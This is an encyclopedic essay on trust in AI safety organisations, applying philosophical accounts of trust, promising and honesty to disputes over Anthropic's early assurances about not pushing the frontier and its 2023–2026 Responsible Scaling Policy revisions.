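# Trust in AI Safety Organisations: Honesty, Commitments and the Evidence for Them

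## What it means to trust an organisation

An AI safety organisation is a nonprofit or company whose leaders say that reducing the risks of advanced AI is central to its purpose. Some are research nonprofits: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for theoretical work on how to keep very capable AI under control; METR, which measures what AI systems can do without human help; and Epoch AI, which collects data on the growth of the field. Others, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, build some of the most capable AI systems, and their founders gave safety as a reason for starting the organisations.

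People who deal with these organisations cannot check most of what they hear. A job applicant sees a few emails and perhaps an interview, and relies on the recruiter to keep the application confidential. An employee sees far more, though seldom the board's discussions, and may have turned down other work because of what a founder said about the mission. Donors get reports and conversations with the director. Legislators hear prepared testimony, and may leave a rule out of a bill because a company's witness says the company already tests its models. The public's main document is often a safety framework, a company's published policy on which AI capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic's, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023, and people still argue over which of its terms were promises. What one of these people learns may have little bearing on the promise another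 cares about, since a company's managers can honour every employment contract and still release a model they had undertaken to test first.

By September 2026, trust in AI companies had become a national policy issue. In the Axios article *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google had endorsed a possible pause in AI development after a series of hacking incidents, and that critics attacked the idea almost immediately. He traced their distrust to money, safety, business and politics. Anthropic's leaders warn that their product might destroy humanity, yet he expected the company to seek $100 billion from investors within days, at a valuation of $2 trillion. The nonprofits that might check the companies have ties to them. Executives who favour open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, fear rules that would restrict them.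 Trump administration officials, including its AI adviser David Sacks, call the push for oversight "regulatory capture", meaning that firms shape the rules to suit themselves; a pause could preserve the leading companies' advantage. Olson concluded that the lack of trust makes swift oversight unlikely.

That is a reporter's reading of opinion in business and Washington, unsupported by a poll, and several of the people he names have money at stake. It also groups rather different complaints under one word. One investor Olson quotes thought Anthropic's chief executive was surely sincere in his proposals for regulation, though they would also help his business. The investor objected to "a few humans in control of intelligence", an objection he could also make to companies whose every statement he believed.

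### Trust and reliance

Philosophers distinguish trusting people from merely relying on them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argues that a person can be betrayed only when relying on another's good will, while a failure of mere reliance can only disappoint. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Had he slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier allows that trust and reliance often mix. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust the shopkeeper to want customers unharmed. Someone might likewise rely on an AI company to test its models because an accident would lose it business, without holding any view about its leaders' good will.

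Baier also treated trust as a relation between three things: a person, someone they trust, and something valued that they entrust to them. The trusted person has discretion over how to look after it, within limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well. This account fits AI safety organisations well, since people who give them money or authority usually let the staff decide how to reduce the risk. Some disputes with these organisations are about whether staff have exceeded that discretion, even though nobody doubts their good will.

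In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), the philosopher Katherine Hawley rejected the view that good will distinguishes trust from mere reliance, because she thought earlier accounts had got distrust wrong. She imagined an honourable opponent who campaigns to have her imprisoned for crimes she did not commit. The opponent bears her ill will, and Hawley cannot rely on her for help. But the opponent acts openly and does not lie, so Hawley need not distrust her. Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, sets out Hawley's alternative definition. One person trusts another with a task when he thinks she is committed to it and relies on her to keep that commitment. He distrusts her when he thinks she has made the commitment but does not rely on her to keep it.

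Distrust therefore presupposes a commitment, as trust does, and much of life involves neither. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives Hawley's example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch. Someone who eats the leftovers relies on the colleague without trusting him. Similarly, the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* points out that people don't distrust their friends just because they can't count on them for champagne five days a week. By this measure, the investor's objection to concentrated power is not distrust. The charge of regulatory capture comes closer if it means that the companies' stated reasons are not their real ones, because people who give legislators a reason commit themselves to its truth.

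Tallant found two gaps in the definition. A shopper believes that an online retailer would deliver by Christmas but buys from a local shop to support it. She does not rely on the retailer, but she does not distrust it either. Elizabeth orders food for an important work dinner and then hears that the caterers are sincere but hopeless. She has no time to change plans, so she still relies on them but no longer trusts them. Tallant proposes asking instead what a person believes the other would do if called upon. Similarly, an applicant may decline a job offer because another one pays better, not because she distrusts the organisation. An employee who does not trust it may stay because she would lose shares by leaving. Counting who joins and who stays is therefore a weak measure of what staff believe.

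### A company that has promised nothing

The leaders of an AI company might publish no safety framework, sign no pledge and never say that they will test anything. Hawley describes a similar case in the Wild West. Two armed strangers meet in the desert, where everyone knows that there are no rules, and neither has promised, even tacitly, to spare the other. If one shoots, he violates an obligation not to shoot and displays many vices, but he is not being untrustworthy.

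So the silent company's leaders may do grave wrong by releasing a dangerous model without betraying anyone's trust. On this account, a rival whose leaders keep nine of their ten promises is awkwardly less trustworthy than a company whose leaders made none, and scoring companies only by broken promises would reward silence. I do not think this is a reason to reject the account.

Trustworthiness is only one criterion for judging a company. A legislator deciding whether to regulate should consider the danger, whether or not anyone promised to avoid it.

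Few AI companies have no commitments. On Hawley's account, commitments can be implicit, come with a role, or even be unwelcome to the person who has them. Founders who raise money and hire staff by saying that safety is central to their purpose will struggle to claim that they made none.

Tallant would drop the requirement of a commitment. On his account, we trust someone to do something if we believe that they ought to do it and would do it if called upon. A traveller who thinks that strangers should not shoot each other, and leaves his gun in its holster, trusts the man opposite, even if unwisely. Tallant's account probably better describes how the public talks about AI companies. Hawley's is more useful for judging a particular organisation's record, because it requires a critic to name a commitment, meaning an undertaking that, like a promise, entitles others to have it carried out. Without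 that step, any moral disagreement with a company can turn into an accusation of bad faith.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

We can believe that someone has a commitment without expecting them to meet it. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reviewed earlier research and identified three grounds for expecting that they will. Ability is skill within a specific domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable, so consistently pursuing profit at all costs is not enough for a firm to have integrity. They built the model to describe one individual's trust in another at work, so applying it to whole organisations stretches it somewhat.

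An organisation can have some of the three qualities, ability, benevolence and integrity, without the others. Suppose a donor pays a research nonprofit to study how often AI systems cheat on tests, and the director promises to publish the results by June, whatever they show. He means it, and he wants the donor to get what she paid for. In April the only engineer who can run the analysis resigns, and June passes with no report. The nonprofit had benevolence and integrity but lacked the ability to do this one task. Suppose instead that the engineer finishes in May, but the director withholds the results because they embarrass a company that he hopes will fund him next year. Hiring another engineer would fix only the first failure, but in July the donor can't tell the two apart, because she has no report in either case.

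Mayer and colleagues use "benevolence" to mean good will towards the person doing the trusting. An organisation's concern for humanity is poor evidence of this. They describe a manager of high integrity who might still use an employee's confidences to benefit the company at the employee's expense. Similarly, staff who care deeply about humanity's survival may be careless of an applicant's time, or may think it acceptable to sacrifice a colleague's interests for the mission.

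### When a group speaks

The director in the example gave his own word, but it is less clear whose word a company's statement is. In the 2017 chapter *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Hawley asked whether groups can be trustworthy or only reliable, as a well-made car is, and tentatively answered that reliability is all we need. A person who asserts something takes responsibility for its truth, whereas a spokesperson reading out a statement is responsible only for doing the job properly. Hawley proposed treating the statement as a reading from a complex machine. We can hold the people who design, run and maintain the machine responsible for its accuracy without supposing that any of them personally asserts what it displays. We can also resent them without knowing their names, much as a householder resents whoever painted graffiti on the front door.

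This helps when staff disagree. Hawley discusses a panel of scientists who had to issue a definitive statement on the genetic hazards of radiation, although they disagreed about the facts. On her view, a group's statement can be legitimate even if no member knows it to be true. It seems reasonable to add that the group must not claim more agreement than there was. If a company's safety researchers are split over a new model, "we have decided that it is safe enough to release" may be an honest report of a decision, but "our safety team is confident" would not be honest.

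A promise that a chief executive makes in the company's name still stands after she leaves, but different people then run the company, and what outsiders knew about their predecessors loses some of its value. A researcher who joined because she trusted a particular head of safety may realise, when he resigns, that she never had a view about the company. Hawley grants that it can be indeterminate whether such trust is directed at the individual, the group or both.

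An employee who posts a personal opinion online commits nobody else to it. The post is still evidence of what people inside the organisation believe, although no one is vouching for that evidence. Cases involving senior people are harder, because their "personal view" may reassure an applicant or a senator before the company disowns it.

Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepts some of Hawley's doubts about directing moral anger at a corporation, but argues that she gave up on group trust too early, because some groups do choose their words and can mislead with them. He imagines a resident worried about pollution from a local factory. She can take the company at its word, read the evidence it filed with the regulator, or have the waste water tested herself. Only the first option exposes her to being misled by the company's choice of words, and Bennett thinks that trust in its commitments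 is the response to that risk.

His view seems stronger for AI companies, partly because of a reservation in Hawley's own argument. She held that the distinction between trustworthiness and reliability matters less for groups because we can simply require institutions, "or at least" public ones, to be reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI are private companies. Where no law requires them to do something, an outsider's claim on them rests largely on what their leaders have promised, and most outsiders have no way to check whether those promises are kept.

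### How far evidence should move a belief

Someone in that position has to judge from fragments such as a late report or a resignation. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a fragment should change a belief. In its odds form it compares two rival hypotheses:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. In symbols, for hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E:

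P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)]

Suppose a householder hires a plumber on a neighbour's recommendation and thinks there is a 20% chance that he is careless about appointments, or odds of 1 to 4. He misses the first visit. If careless plumbers miss 30% of their visits and careful ones miss 10%, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the odds that he is careless rise to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. That is more than double her original estimate, but he is still more likely to be careful than careless.

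If he misses a second visit for an unrelated reason, she multiplies the odds by 3 again and gets 9 to 4, or about 69%. But if his van broke down on Monday and stayed in the garage all week, both absences have the same cause, and the second should hardly change her estimate. If careless plumbers are as friendly on the phone as careful ones, his friendly manner has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her estimate at all.

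## What counts as a commitment, and when one is broken

A plumber's missed visit is a sign of carelessness only if he had agreed to come, not if he had said he might look in on Monday. Similarly, disputes about AI companies are often about what a company's leaders had committed to do, even when both sides agree about what it did.

### Promises, plans and impressions

Suppose a tenant wants to put an expensive kitchen into his rented flat but worries that the landlady will sell. She might say, "I promise not to sell before next summer." He then has a claim on her, and she needs his agreement or a very good reason to sell sooner. Or she might say, "I'm planning to keep the flat." This is a statement of intention, which is honest if she has the plan when she speaks, and she remains free to change the plan later.

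The lease might contain a rule against selling during the tenancy and a clause that lets the landlord change the rules. How much the rule protects the tenant depends on how much notice the clause requires. If the landlord must give ninety days' notice, the tenant can count on the rule for at least ninety days. If she can change it on the day she sells, he has little more than a statement of intention, although the word "rule" may lead him to expect more.

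She might also say nothing. Suppose the tenant mentions that he is about to order the kitchen, since she would obviously never sell. She has already hired an estate agent, but she smiles and doesn't correct him. She hasn't lied or promised anything, yet most people would think she had wronged him.

### When an impression binds

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave an account of such cases in his article *Promises and Practices* (1990) and his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thought that promises bind people because of the expectations they create in others, and that the obligation does not depend on a social custom of promising. In his example, a man throws his spear at a deer and it lands across a fast river. A stranger on the far bank has thrown a boomerang that landed on the man's side. The man leads the stranger to believe that he will return the boomerang if the stranger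 returns the spear. The stranger throws the spear back. If the man then walks off with both weapons, he has done wrong, even if neither of them has ever heard of promising.

Under Scanlon's principle of fidelity, an expectation binds like a promise when one person deliberately leads another to expect that he will do something, knows that the other wants assurance, and acts to provide it, and when both people know all this. The first person must then do it unless the other releases him or he has some special justification. Warning the other person that he has changed his mind, or offering compensation, is not enough.

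Scanlon also described weaker duties. People must take care not to lead others into reasonable but false expectations that will cause them serious loss. Anyone who has led someone into such an expectation, even through carelessness, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning is often enough.

The smiling landlady therefore owes her tenant a warning before he pays for the kitchen, because her smile encouraged his mistake, but she does not have to keep the flat. If he had asked whether she meant to sell, and she had shaken her head to reassure him, she would have been as bound as if she had promised not to. As a rule, people who let a false impression stand have a duty to correct it. They have a duty to make it true only if they used it to give someone an assurance that he wanted.

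This is more complicated for companies, because the recruiter who gives an assurance is seldom the person who later decides whether to honour it. But executives who know what their recruiters are saying and let them continue are at least in the landlady's position.

### The belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In its early years, many people concerned with AI safety believed the company would not "push the frontier", meaning it would not build AI systems more capable than the best that already existed. By April 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considered Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and programming tool Claude Code to be very clearly the frontier.

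Several people have described what Anthropic staff told them. Mowshowitz quotes Ruben Bloom, who says that in 2022 Anthropic employees told him in conversation that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier", as a reason to worry less about their working there. Bloom's account is first-hand, but he does not name the employees. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wrote in a comment on Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had followed up with many employees about what he "perceived to be a promise", and that many of them disputed that Anthropic had violated one. Habryka concedes that the evidence is largely private and so looks ambiguous from outside. The essayist Gwern Branwen has written that he came away from an October 2022 conversation with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinking that Anthropic would train frontier models for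 research but would release only its second-best ones and let competitors move first.

Mikhail Samin made the charge most directly, in his 2025 essay *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*. He alleged that Anthropic pushed the frontier after Amodei had often said in private that it would not. Samin relies on other people's recollections, so his account is hearsay. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post asserts that Amodei gave early investors the same assurance, but offers no source. Mowshowitz had the same impression, but allows that "a lot of telephone games" may have shaped it.

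The public record contains less. *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, says that the company generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. It adds that Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. These sentences describe a practice and the reasons for it, but include no promise about later models. Mowshowitz quotes the philosopher Robert Long, who tentatively suggested that Anthropic's official stance did not strictly entail the belief, but that the company encouraged it and benefited from it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepts much of this. He thinks that talk of not pushing the frontier did more than the company's written policy to recruit people worried about safety, and he regrets whatever part he played.

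The listeners may have heard a firmer promise than Anthropic made. "Pushing the frontier" might mean training the best model, releasing it, publishing the methods or speeding up the whole field, and someone who hears "we'd rather not accelerate things" may remember "we won't". The accounts also differ. The policy Branwen described allows Anthropic to train frontier models, while the sentence Bloom remembers seems not to. But the listeners knew the field well, and Bloom recalls the word "commits", which makes a misunderstanding less likely.

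The same evidence is also consistent with leaders having spoken unclearly. If so, they failed to take the care that Scanlon asks for, and they owed people a correction once they learned that some were choosing jobs based on a misunderstanding. Mowshowitz says he saw no sign that anyone tried to correct it.

Alternatively, the leaders may have changed their minds. Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, which suggests that the early caution was real. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, holding back may have seemed to achieve much less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic can do more to move other companies towards better practices when it leads, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He says that the company has tried for six years to manage this tension and has made many mistakes. If the early assurances were statements of intention,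 Anthropic's leaders were free to revise them, but they should have told the people who had relied on them.

No public evidence shows that anyone at Anthropic meant to be misunderstood, but the harshest reading is that the vagueness was deliberate. If it was, one would expect different audiences to have heard different things. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic was telling investors it would build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful one at the time. That would be hard to reconcile with what Bloom remembers hearing, but it would be compatible with the policy Branwen described, since a company can train a model without releasing it.

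The evidence that the company failed to correct a useful impression is therefore stronger than the evidence that it broke a promise. Bloom and others like him may have a stronger complaint, because if they asked for an assurance and got one, the people who gave it were bound by it.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

The argument about Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), is better documented. The first version set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place as its models reached higher levels of capability. In the passage that people later argued about, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". This commitment applied whenever its ability to scale up its models outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the corresponding ASL.

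By version 2 the policy also contained a clause about competitors, which Mowshowitz quotes. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, "Anthropic might lower its Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the danger. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

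The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the company's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) give this history:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with the undertaking to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaced preset tests with a broader case that a model is far from each threshold; allowed up to six months between full assessments instead of three |
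| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added thresholds for weapons and for AI research; dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI-research threshold; stated that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
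| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the AI-research threshold again; reduced the number of staff who must see full risk reports; required disclosure of redactions |

Version 3.4 was still the newest on Anthropic's policy page when the company updated that page on 2 December 2026.

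Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) caused the dispute. It states that the previous policy had "committed" the company to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic gave up that commitment in the new version. It listed the safeguards it thought the whole industry needed, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept a separate, less demanding list of measures it planned to take regardless of its competitors.

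The company also took on new duties. It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the danger from its models. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a model that crosses the AI-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

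An appendix makes some undertakings depend on what competitors do. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model above that threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if all competitors at that level can show strong safety measures and its own are worse. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development or deployment.

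### The argument that Anthropic broke a commitment

Mowshowitz and Habryka both think that it did. Their case comes down to four premises.

1. **Anthropic undertook to pause.** The 2023 text contains the words "we commit to pause", and nothing in that sentence makes the pause depend on what competitors do. Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic had always left itself some room, but he thinks the earlier wording suggested an exception for emergencies.

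2. **Employees told outsiders that the undertaking was firm.** Habryka says that on more than a dozen occasions they told him that the RSP "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had his sailors bind him. Some said that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. When a critic complained online that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, and that the critic seemed not to have read it.

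3. **People relied on this, and Anthropic gained from it.** Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, says that the company and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics and to recruit people worried about safety. He says they also used them to argue for voluntary measures at a time when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas agrees that the policy played some role in recruitment and expects that some dismissing of critics went on. He disputes the point about regulation, since Anthropic hoped that governments would turn such commitments into law.

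4. **Anthropic withdrew the undertaking without these people's agreement, and without using its own exception.** The clause about competitors applied only when a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.0 Anthropic explained that it was preparing for a world in which careful developers pause while careless ones press on, and added that this situation had not yet arisen. It rewrote the rule instead of invoking the exception.

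Habryka argued that Anthropic could break a commitment by revising the policy, even though it had always reserved the right to revise it. He gave an example from his own site, LessWrong. Suppose a user worries that the staff might pass on his private messages, and they point him to a privacy policy in which they commit never to do so. A week later they use a revision clause to change the policy, and hand over the messages. The user would not accept that the staff had only been telling him what the policy said at the time. If Anthropic wanted complete freedom to change course, Habryka argued, its staff should have told people that the document committed the company to nothing.

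### The reply

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He says he wanted them to put pressure on companies to build safeguards, to try out rules that governments might adopt, and to spread a common understanding of the risks, and that he never regarded them as a way to make one company stop while others continued. METR's original proposal included an escape clause for a developer whose competitors were racing ahead. He adds that Anthropic's policy always included a statement that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

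Karnofsky also argues that the rigid requirements had begun to distort the company's safety work. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Once that happened, the policy seemed to require protection against the hacking programmes of major states, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND report which found the highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible". In Karnofsky's account, staff could try measures that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope they would be enough. Anyone who judged that a model had crossed a threshold might have triggered a ruinous pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

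He also thinks a pause would not have alerted the world. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped work in that "grey zone" would have looked deluded and helped its rivals. He concludes that Anthropic was openly correcting a design flaw before it could do more harm.

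Thomas defends the new policy but is more critical of how the old one was presented. He says no version made clear what a "commitment" was, and the early ones had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". Yet he says much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He thinks this showed poor judgement and includes himself among those at fault. He also considers the exchange with Hubinger a bad example. Hubinger says he was only explaining what the policy stated, not claiming that it could never change.

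### Whether the reply succeeds

The revision clause is a good answer to part of the charge. Someone who had read only the policy could expect Anthropic to follow it while it was in force, and to change it openly and through the proper procedure. By this narrow standard, the company's lapses look small. In 2024 it admitted to a few, including finishing a round of tests three days late. But the standard is limited, because under it the three-day delay is a breach and the removal of the pause is not.

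People who asked staff for assurance have a better claim. If a researcher asked whether Anthropic would really pause, and an employee told her that the company had bound itself to do so, the case comes close to meeting Scanlon's conditions. She asked because she doubted the document, so a clause she could have found in it does not cancel the employee's assurance. Karnofsky's own words support her claim, since he says that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

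His complaint about the evidence is fair. He has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of it, and he cannot recall meeting such a case himself. Habryka's conversations are detailed, but they are one man's memories, and Hubinger disputes the meaning of the best-documented exchange. Mowshowitz mentions that Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause, which suggests that Hubinger believed what he was saying.

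An organisation can arguably break an undertaking to pause before the time to pause has come. An English court accepted a similar point about contracts in *Hochster v De la Tour* (1853). A man had hired a courier for a tour starting in June, then wrote in May that he no longer needed him, and the court let the courier sue at once. The early notice still had some value, since it left the courier free to look for other work. Mowshowitz likewise thanks Anthropic for early notice, because he would rather hear in February that a commitment is gone than discover it on the day of a dangerous release.

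The notice could have come sooner. Karnofsky began pushing for the new approach in February 2025, and Thomas says staff could read early discussion of something similar that January. Someone who joined Anthropic later that year because of the pause may have relied on a rule that colleagues were already trying to replace. Thomas answers that there was no single moment of decision, only drafts and discussion, and a company can't announce every proposal its staff debate. But Anthropic could have asked employees to stop describing the rule as fixed.

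On balance, Anthropic broke a commitment to the people its staff had assured that the pause was firm. The number of such people is unknown. For everyone else, Anthropic changed a policy it had reserved the right to change, though it had described that policy in stronger language than this right justified.

### Whether the change was wise

Habryka accepts all of that and still thinks Anthropic was right to drop the old RSP. He calls it unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it, but he also says that people who break promises should answer for them. A driver who misses a friend's wedding to take an injured cyclist to hospital has made the right choice but still owes the friend an explanation and an apology. Similarly, Karnofsky argues that the old requirements did harm, and even if he is right, people may still have been entitled to expect Anthropic to meet them.

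He argues for the change partly by predicting that staff will work harder towards goals they can reach. Some evidence supports this prediction. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders to whom it offers rewards for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. But the company chose the goal because it looked achievable, so reaching it is little evidence of whether the company will do things that are much harder or more expensive.

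Mowshowitz thinks that fear of public anger gave the old commitments their force, and that Karnofsky is treating the anger as a reason to abolish them. The LessWrong commenter aysja worried instead that if staff felt pressure to understate risks because a pause would be so costly, that casts doubt on the company's ability to govern itself, and that Anthropic had responded by removing the commitment to pause. Karnofsky replied that he meant ordinary psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, and that looser rules are not necessarily more reckless. He also expects people to write more honest Risk Reports when they don't have to fear the consequences of their findings. That is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it because they see only the finished reports.

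Critics also objected that Anthropic blamed a lack of political will after its own leaders had dismissed the idea of a pause. Amodei has since moved some way towards the critics' position. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly, although in November he still described stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Anthropic delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

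Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant loss to itself. This pause qualifies only if it lasts long enough and the company loses enough by it. The pause supports Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic might hold back without having committed to do so. But it isn't evidence of what the company would have done if its leaders had thought holding back was a mistake, which is when a commitment matters.

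### What a well-made commitment would specify

Much of this dispute was avoidable. If a company's leaders want others to rely on a commitment, they can state what will trigger it, what they will then do and for how long, and who may change it and with how much notice.

The trigger for a commitment should be something that people outside the company, or at least an independent reviewer, can observe. Amodei wrote in November that if Anthropic's leaders ever stopped believing that AI can be built safely, "we would stop". He may well mean it, but only those leaders can tell when that has happened. Written thresholds are better if they don't change, but Anthropic has revised its AI-research threshold twice since February. For a model to cross it under version 3.4, AI must have made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The overall rate must also have risen to about double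 its earlier pace, unless the models could replace the company's entire research staff. Anthropic's undertaking to delay when it is in the lead depends on this threshold, so each revision can change when the undertaking applies, even if its own wording stays the same.

A newer pledge specifies the action and its duration more clearly. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes Amodei's undertaking that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve the capabilities of future models. Staff, or an evaluator with access to the company's records, could tell whether Anthropic was keeping to that. Even a clear pledge can ask too little, though, and Häggström finds this wait absurdly short. Parekh notes that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the same rule in law.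 The 14-day wait is also "an experiment", and the pledge, as Häggström quotes it, does not specify who may end the experiment or how much warning they must give.

Under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Anthropic need only publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without notice. A researcher who turned down another job because of a rule in the policy could learn that the rule had been removed only on the day the change took effect. Six months' notice would give her time to object or look for other work, and would give legislators who had left a rule out of a bill some chance to put it back.

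## Honesty beyond not saying false things

Staff at AI safety organisations can mislead outsiders without ever stating a falsehood, by keeping secrets or choosing which facts to mention. A landlady does something similar if she smiles while her tenant plans his kitchen and lets him go on believing something she knows is wrong. People who work on AI risk have proposed several standards for judging such conduct, which differ in how much a speaker owes the listener.

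### Four standards

The simplest standard of honesty is literal truth, which means never saying anything false. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls this the wizard's code, after the wizards in Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who may keep the truth to themselves but never state a falsehood. As he states it, the rule forbids people from saying something they believe is false when listeners will probably go on thinking they believe it, so jokes and quotations are allowed. Under this rule, a woman selling a house with a cellar that floods may not tell a buyer that it has never flooded, but she may tell him truthfully that she had it painted last month and let him conclude that it is dry.

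Yudkowsky proposed a second standard, meta-honesty, for people who admit that they would sometimes lie. They should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and strictly truthful about when they would lie. A meta-honest man may lie to the police about a fugitive marijuana seller in his spare room if he thinks the seller's freedom is at stake, but he may not assure a friend that he would never tell such a lie. Yudkowsky warns against reading the rule as permission to tell any lie that the speaker admits to in advance. The speaker should be ready to defend each exception in public, even to someone who has never heard of meta-honesty. If Yudkowsky wanted to hide a secret date, he would say that he couldn't tell you where he had been rather than lie about it.

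*The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty* (Chana Messinger and Andrew Critch, 2022) proposes a test of honesty for both people and organisations. Strangers see an organisation's outer layer, and staff see deeper layers as they are promoted. Under the test, each layer may hide what lies deeper but must not mislead about it. People who move inward will learn new things, but the kind of thing they learn should not shock them. For example, a man who says he keeps his health private may conceal his gout and diabetes. If he also runs a cocaine business, he fails the test, because his remark about health gave no hint that he was hiding crimes. In another example, someone asks whether he may take notes on a conversation, then uses them to mock the other person in a group chat. He could have passed by also asking to share his unfiltered thoughts with colleagues.

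Deep honesty depends on what the speaker is trying to do. A deeply honest person explains what she believes, including whatever weakens her case, and leaves listeners to react as they see fit. She does not select true facts to produce the reaction she wants. She may keep a confidence, and she may simplify if she tells people she is doing so. The woman selling the house can decline to explain why she is moving, but she can't talk about fresh paint to keep the buyer from thinking about floods.

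### Why absolute honesty fails at the edges

Yudkowsky likes the wizard's code, "never say anything false", and treats it as his own default. People who see him keep it have more reason to believe him, and he thinks checking each sentence for truth helps a person notice self-deception. But he would lie to the Gestapo about Jews hidden in his attic, and he thinks even extremely honest people would agree. If so, the code can't be all they believe about honesty.

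He also worries, less dramatically, about fairness. Someone who feels terrible but is quick with words can answer "How are you?" with "Getting along". Other people need time to find a sentence that is both polite and true, and their awkward silence reveals how they feel. He also doubts that listeners value literal truth as much as he does. He cites a paper reporting seven experiments with 3,883 participants, in which speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie, while their listeners often thought the opposite.

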